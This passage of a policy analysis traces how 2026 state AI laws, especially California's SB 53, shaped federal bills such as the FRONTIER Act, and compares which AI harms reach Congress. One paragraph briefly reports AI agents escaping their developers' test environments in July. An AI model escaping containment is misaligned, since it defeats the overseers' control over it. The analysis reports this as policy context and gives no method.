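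Anthropic had also been circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress. Politico published it in October, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's draft would not have required evaluators to have a license. To block a model, the government would first have had to convince a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas under H.R. 9925 the Secretary's order takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

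On November 19, Trahan published a revision that lets states keep stronger laws, changing the federal standard from a ceiling to a floor. The midterm elections 16 days earlier are a likely reason, because they put Pallone, who had already insisted on a floor in the KIDS Act, in line to chair the House committee that handles such bills. With him as chair, a bill that cancels stronger state laws would be hard to get through the committee.

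The change would also give companies less reason to support the bill, since they could still face a stricter rule in California or New York. It would take away the main thing the sponsors had to offer Republicans, a single national rule. To get past a filibuster, the sponsors would need about 13 Republican senators this year or about six in the new Senate, and President Trump would have to sign the bill.

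The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of a competing proposal, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A few months earlier, the White House had helped stop Fiefia's bill in Maloy's state. Her involvement may be a coincidence, but it shows that the administration's opposition has not settled the question among Utah Republicans. With only weeks left in the session, the outline is mostly preparation for the next Congress, and H.R. 9925 will expire at the end of this one.

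### Why Congress took an interest in 2026

Concern about AI's dangers, as well as action by the states, prompted these bills. Trahan named the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a motive. When she released the June draft, she said the threats AI poses to national security, safety and the workforce were "growing by the day," according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward*. The White House was worried as well. Days earlier, Trump had signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported.

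In July, AI agents escaped from their developers' test environments. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited one case in support of the FRONTIER Act when she helped introduce it, saying that an advanced system had broken out "just this week" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The escape explains little of the bill's content, because her colleagues had published most of the framework seven weeks earlier and the official summary is dated July 21.

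These events would probably have produced some federal bill on frontier models even if no state had acted. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced theirs on September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. Their bill would have the Energy Department test advanced models before companies could release them, while the two House texts follow the states' system of published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. This comparison rests on only one other bill, but it suggests that the states affected the design of the House bill much more than the decision to write one.

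### How much of the FRONTIER Act came from the states

SB 53 became law eight months before the June draft, and New York's version about five months before, so both could have influenced it. But the idea of singling out models above 10^26 operations came from the federal government. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies to report on such models, and Wiener used the same threshold in SB 1047 the next year. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by the end of that year the threshold was in the laws of two states, and the House sponsors could have taken it from there.

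The published frameworks also derive from industry practice. SB 53's findings state that major developers were already writing and publishing them voluntarily. The state and federal texts would therefore be somewhat alike even if the House drafters had never read California's law, because both describe what the same few companies already do.

That can't explain the definition of catastrophic risk. Lawmakers had picked different numbers, such as $500 million in damage in SB 1047 and 100 people in New York's first version. The combination of 50 people, $1 billion and a single incident, followed by the same list of crimes and nearly the same exclusions, comes from California. House drafters could have taken it from New York, Illinois or an advocate's draft, but those would also have been copies of California's. Among federal AI bills with a state counterpart, this is the clearest case of borrowing.

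The sponsors cite state laws in general as their reasons for the bill, and none of them credits California for the text. In their announcement, they promise a uniform standard "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations," and Peters, who had once asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, praised the bill as an alternative to 50 sets of rules. When Peters explained why the bill had improved since June, he thanked researchers, experts and civil society advocates but didn't mention the state lawmakers who had written the open letter, so it is hard to tell how much the letter mattered.

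DeShazo and Freeman's argument fits this case better than the earlier ones. Once three large states had passed similar laws, developers had a practical reason to want one federal version, and they could accept its content because they were already complying with most of it in California. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025 and a year later was circulating a federal bill that would override some state laws. The sponsors' home states fit the argument less well. Obernolte and Peters are from California, but the other four sponsors are from Massachusetts, Florida, Indiana and Virginia, none of which has a frontier law. These four took up the subject without a law at home, perhaps because a frontier developer has to follow California's rules wherever its customers live.

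## Which AI harms pass from the states to Congress

State frontier safety laws supplied more text to a federal bill than any other state AI measure, but neither chamber has voted on that bill. State laws on intimate deepfakes supplied much less, but Congress has enacted a federal law on the subject. State action may therefore steer Congress toward narrow harms, such as a fake nude of a particular girl, and away from catastrophic risk. If so, the subjects that states legislate on most should also get furthest in Congress, and members who work on narrow harms should have less time for broad ones or less interest in them.

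### Counting bills and laws by subject

The AI laws that states enact differ in subject from the bills their legislators propose. Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School of public affairs sorted 888 state AI bills from 2019 to 2024. Most concerned the government's own use of AI (296 bills), private companies' use (264) or studies and task forces (169). Some bills could count under several subjects. Government use was still the largest group in 2025, at 20% of bills, according to the American Enterprise Institute. But of the 144 laws that states enacted that year, 67 restricted deepfakes and only 22 covered government use, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*.

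Few state laws regulate AI companies in general. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus?* found that 33 of 276 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025, or 12%, had rules specifically for companies that develop or deploy AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* tracked 210 bills in 2025 that could affect private companies, of which 20 passed. Bills covering many industries were even rarer in 2026, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), because legislators were writing separate bills for health care, employment and chatbots.

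Steptoe's federal tracker of August 3, 2026, lists about 190 bills. About six in ten would direct federal agencies to do things such as study a problem or write voluntary guidelines. Roughly a dozen deal with children and chatbots, seven with sexual images, and five with AI in elections. Five would put duties on developers of the most powerful or dangerous models. Only one bill had become law, and ten others had passed one chamber.

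The table compares these 11 bills with state laws. The state figures for deepfakes, government use and frontier models come from MultiState's count of 144 laws from 2025. Those for chatbots and health insurers come from the 109 AI laws that Brennen counted in the first half of 2026.

| Subject | State laws | Share of that state total | Federal bills that passed at least one chamber | Share of the 11 |
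|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 67 | 47% | 2 | 18% |
| Government's own use of AI | 22 | 15% | 2 | 18% |
| Companion chatbots | 14 | 13% | 1 | 9% |
| Health insurers' use of AI | At least 6 | 6% | 0 | 0% |
| Safety of frontier models | 2 | 1% | 0 | 0% |
| Advice and training for small businesses | – | – | 3 | 27% |
| Defense, terrorism and supply chains | – | – | 3 | 27% |

Deepfakes account for 67 of the 144 state measures (47%) and 2 of the 11 federal measures (18%). The federal count is so small that a single vote changes the result. If the Senate had not passed the DEFIANCE Act, the federal share would be 10%. If only enacted laws counted, it would be 100%, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act is the only enacted law on the list.

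MultiState sorts state laws partly by subject and partly by who has to comply, so it has no separate total for employment or health. Its deepfake count includes laws on elections and fraud, while both federal bills are about sexual images. Steptoe chose which bills to include and listed the yearly defense bill as one item, however many AI provisions it has.

A fairer comparison covers only measures that restrict what people or companies do with AI. Leaving aside the defense bill, the federal bills that clearly do this are the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the DEFIANCE Act and the KIDS Act. Two of the three (67%) concern deepfakes, compared with 71% of the 95 state laws of 2025 that restricted deepfakes or put mandates on private companies. The close match is partly luck, because the federal share falls to 50% if the bill the House passed in September on who pays for data centers' electricity also counts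 as an AI restriction.

Congress has enacted much more on AI if the count includes parts of larger laws. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, found 147 AI laws or provisions enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111, or 76%, came from defense authorization acts. A second Observatory article found that most of them commissioned studies, supported research or training, or brought experts together. Very few put concrete requirements on AI systems. Most of what Congress enacts on AI is therefore defense policy, in which the states have almost no part, so any state influence has to be in the small remainder.

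### What state legislators vote for

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, studied 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law. Using event history analysis, they found that states were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high, perhaps because legislators did not want to seem to be promoting a technology that might take people's jobs. AI laws in neighboring or politically similar states made no significant difference. The study therefore found no sign that AI laws were spreading from state to state before ChatGPT appeared, though with so few adoptions it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

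Parinandi and colleagues also analyzed more than 1,700 votes that state legislators cast on final passage. Two readers separated the bills that protected the public, for instance from discriminatory software, from the rest, which were mostly about economic development. On the protective bills, the estimated chance of a yes vote was 99.8% for a Democrat and 84% for a Republican. On the rest, the parties did not clearly differ. Nearly all bills that reach a final vote pass, so a gap of 16 percentage points seldom defeats a bill in a state legislature. The same gap could matter more in the U.S. Senate, where 41 members can block a bill.

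Legislators often assign a new subject to a study group first. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up AI committees or task forces, and 18 of these had published reports. The paper compared the risks in those reports with the risks in a database of research papers.

| Risk | State committee reports that mention it | Research papers that mention it |
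|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 61% | 63% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 44% | 40% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 0% | 48% |

The committees recommended education about AI, risk assessments, human oversight and more openness from companies. Many of these recommendations were too vague to enact, and some committees mainly asked for more study. Vermont's committee advised against new state regulation for now. Industry was well represented. For example, of the 35 outside people who informed New Jersey's report, 19 came from companies and three from civic groups.

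These reports count against the idea that the states have steered attention toward narrow harms from the start. The committees had little interest in catastrophic risk, but the remedies they favored most were broad. Risk assessments for important AI systems were central to Colorado's original act, and Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of that kind of law in 2026. The narrowing seems to happen later, once a bill has opponents. A state may also legislate on risks its committee didn't discuss. The California report in the sample dates from 2023, and the state's frontier law grew out of a different group's report two years later.

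Migineishvili and colleagues also cite Parinandi and colleagues as finding that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. But the earlier study found that legislators were more likely to vote for a consumer protection bill if they sat on the legislative committee that handled it, which is not evidence that task forces lead to laws.

### Why some harms get further

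Bills seem to do better when lawmakers can meet the victims. Teenagers depicted in fake nudes campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and parents whose children had died campaigned for chatbot rules. Job applicants seldom know when software has rejected them, so few can testify, and no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe as large as those the safety laws describe. But identifiable victims are not enough. Robert Williams's wrongful arrest did not lead Congress to restrict facial recognition, and people whose real intimate images had appeared online waited years for a federal criminal law.

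Agreement between the parties is another likely reason. In 2025 only California and New York, both run by Democrats, passed companion chatbot laws. Brennen found that in the first half of 2026, six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed chatbot laws or similar ones. The parties agreed more on regulating chatbots than on how to do it. Only 31% of 2026 AI laws had sponsors from both parties, almost the same share as in 2025, and bills that Republicans supported were more likely to have strong age checks and parental controls.

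Such agreement may not last. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, describes how early AI policymaking looked bipartisan before it split along party lines. The *State Technology Policy Report 2025* from NYU's CSMaP found that Democratic states prioritized privacy, taxes and antitrust, while Republican states prioritized children's online safety, data centers and cryptocurrency. Child safety may therefore have done well in Congress partly because Republicans control both chambers. If Democratic committee chairs start moving bills on AI discrimination in the next Congress, the majority party's priorities strongly influenced which harms Congress took up from the states. If child safety still gets most of the votes, agreement between the parties probably matters more.

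Weak organized opposition is the explanation that best fits the cases. Large platforms endorsed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which required little beyond what they already did, while police fought limits on facial recognition and business groups fought Colorado's discrimination act. Colorado's deepfake and discrimination bills are useful to compare because the same governor and largely the same legislature dealt with both. Colorado enacted three deepfake laws in 2024 and 2025, according to DU CAID, which reports on AI bills in the state. During that time its discrimination act ran into delays, and the legislature later replaced it.

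A broad bill can also provoke opposition. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, found that states with well-educated populations tend to introduce more ambitious and technically demanding bills, which divide the groups involved. Weak opposition doesn't guarantee passage. The DEFIANCE Act has few organized opponents but remains stuck in the House, apparently because of who its sponsor is. Free-speech law was probably a larger obstacle than organized opposition to the federal bill on election deepfakes, which also failed to pass.

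The states' traditional powers explain which AI laws states pass better than they explain which ones Congress passes. States have long regulated insurance, professional licenses and consumer fraud, so they could easily add AI rules in these areas. At least six new state laws in 2026 restricted health insurers' use of AI, in Republican Iowa as well as Democratic Washington. But Congress has left most insurance regulation to the states since 1945, so the spread of state insurance laws creates little pressure for a federal one. Bills on AI in Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, have not passed either chamber. The issue of intimate images passed from the states to Congress partly because Section 230 made it hard for states to force websites to take the images down.

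The exemptions in federal proposals probably had less effect. Brennen thinks the ones for child safety and data centers in President Trump's December 2025 order may have pushed states toward those subjects. Chatbot laws did multiply, but the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths could explain that by themselves. States passed 28 data-center laws by July 1, 2026, compared with 27 by the same date in 2025, although more of the new ones restricted data centers instead of giving them tax breaks. States also kept passing laws on health insurers and on prices set by AI, though neither subject had an exemption.

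The order also threatened states' broadband money, but Brennen's figures show no clear effect. As of July 1, states that had passed AI laws in 2026 averaged $742 million in broadband funds, compared with $921 million for the other states, which could suggest that states with more to lose were more cautious. California has since acted, and moving it into the first group reverses the pattern, with averages of $874 million for states that acted and $780 million for the rest.

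### Whether attention to one harm crowds out another

The best-known argument about crowding out is the opposite one, in which some critics say that warnings about human extinction distract people from the damage AI is already doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs a version in which the warnings increase hype and investment in AI, which draws attention away from present harms. It replies that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the warnings, and that more hype would not necessarily make people neglect present harms.

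*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the idea in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about immediate harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read none. In the first and third experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third, they rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

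The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, belief that AI could cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, the only result that supported the critics. It just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

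The experiments are good evidence about how the public reacts to a few headlines, but much weaker evidence about legislatures. A survey participant can worry more about everything at once, while a committee has limited hearing days. Participants also gave their ratings right after reading, so the results can't show what years of campaigning would do. Hoes and Gilardi's central test did not measure whether stories about deepfakes reduce concern about catastrophic risk, which is the effect that matters here. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that their results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

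Some evidence from Congress suggests that work on one kind of AI harm does not simply crowd out work on the other. The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the DEFIANCE Act by unanimous consent, which takes very little floor time. Several members also work on both kinds of harm. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal sponsored the GUARD Act on chatbots and a bill to test advanced models for loss of control. Representative Houchin, who wrote the SAFE BOTs Act, helped introduce the FRONTIER Act. Committee staff time is harder to observe and may be the scarcer resource.

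A more serious possibility is that bargaining over some harms crowds out protection against others. Senator Blackburn's December 2025 outline would have given up state laws on catastrophic risk in exchange for federal protections for children and artists. No such deal has passed, but one could strengthen protection against one harm while unintentionally weakening protection against another.

Narrow laws could also reassure voters that Congress has dealt with AI, as Edelman expected, so that they stop asking for more. None of the evidence above tests this directly.

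### The case for starting with narrow laws

The opposing view is that narrow laws make broader ones easier to pass, because legislators learn the vocabulary, agencies hire people who understand the technology, and groups that worked together once can do so again. Parinandi and colleagues found that states that had already considered more AI bills were more likely to introduce new ones and, in one of two models, more likely to enact them. Legislatures' growing experience could explain this pattern, but so could a few states having more legislators interested in AI.

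After California passed its 2025 chatbot law, legislators there proposed requiring companies to complete risk assessments before releasing a companion chatbot, a much heavier duty than reminding a child that she is talking to a machine. Connecticut passed whistleblower protections for employees of frontier developers but not the rest of the California and New York package. A later legislature could add to those protections, or it might treat the subject as closed.

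Experience enforcing rules on one AI harm may be of limited use for another. For example, checking whether a website removes images within 48 hours does not teach an FTC lawyer how to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The evidence for coalitions is stronger. Child-safety groups supplied much of the public case against the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, which would also have suspended laws on catastrophic risk. The Senate removed the moratorium, and within three months California enacted SB 53, which regulates the most dangerous models. People who mainly wanted to protect children from chatbots had helped preserve the state's power to do so. That coalition could break up if Congress offered the child-safety groups what they wanted in exchange for no longer defending the other state laws.

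### How far the frontier laws weaken the claim

Congress has given the safety of frontier models more attention than the number of state laws would suggest. Such laws made up about 1% of the state AI laws that MultiState counted in 2025, but members have introduced several bills on the subject, and one of them copies state text more closely than any other federal AI bill. Two or three state laws were enough to draw this attention because they were in large states and applied to the few companies that build these models.

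Those companies also changed their position. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, reports that OpenAI endorsed Illinois's bill after opposing earlier bills of this kind. OpenAI described the process as reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that state action can only lead Congress to address narrow harms.

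A weaker version of the claim holds, that bills on narrow harms get further. Congress has enacted a law on intimate images and the House has voted on chatbots, while no frontier bill has reached the floor of either chamber. The duties in the successful frontier laws also matter. After the veto of SB 1047, California's legislators still covered the broad harm but dropped the general duty of reasonable care, and federal drafters then borrowed the narrower text.
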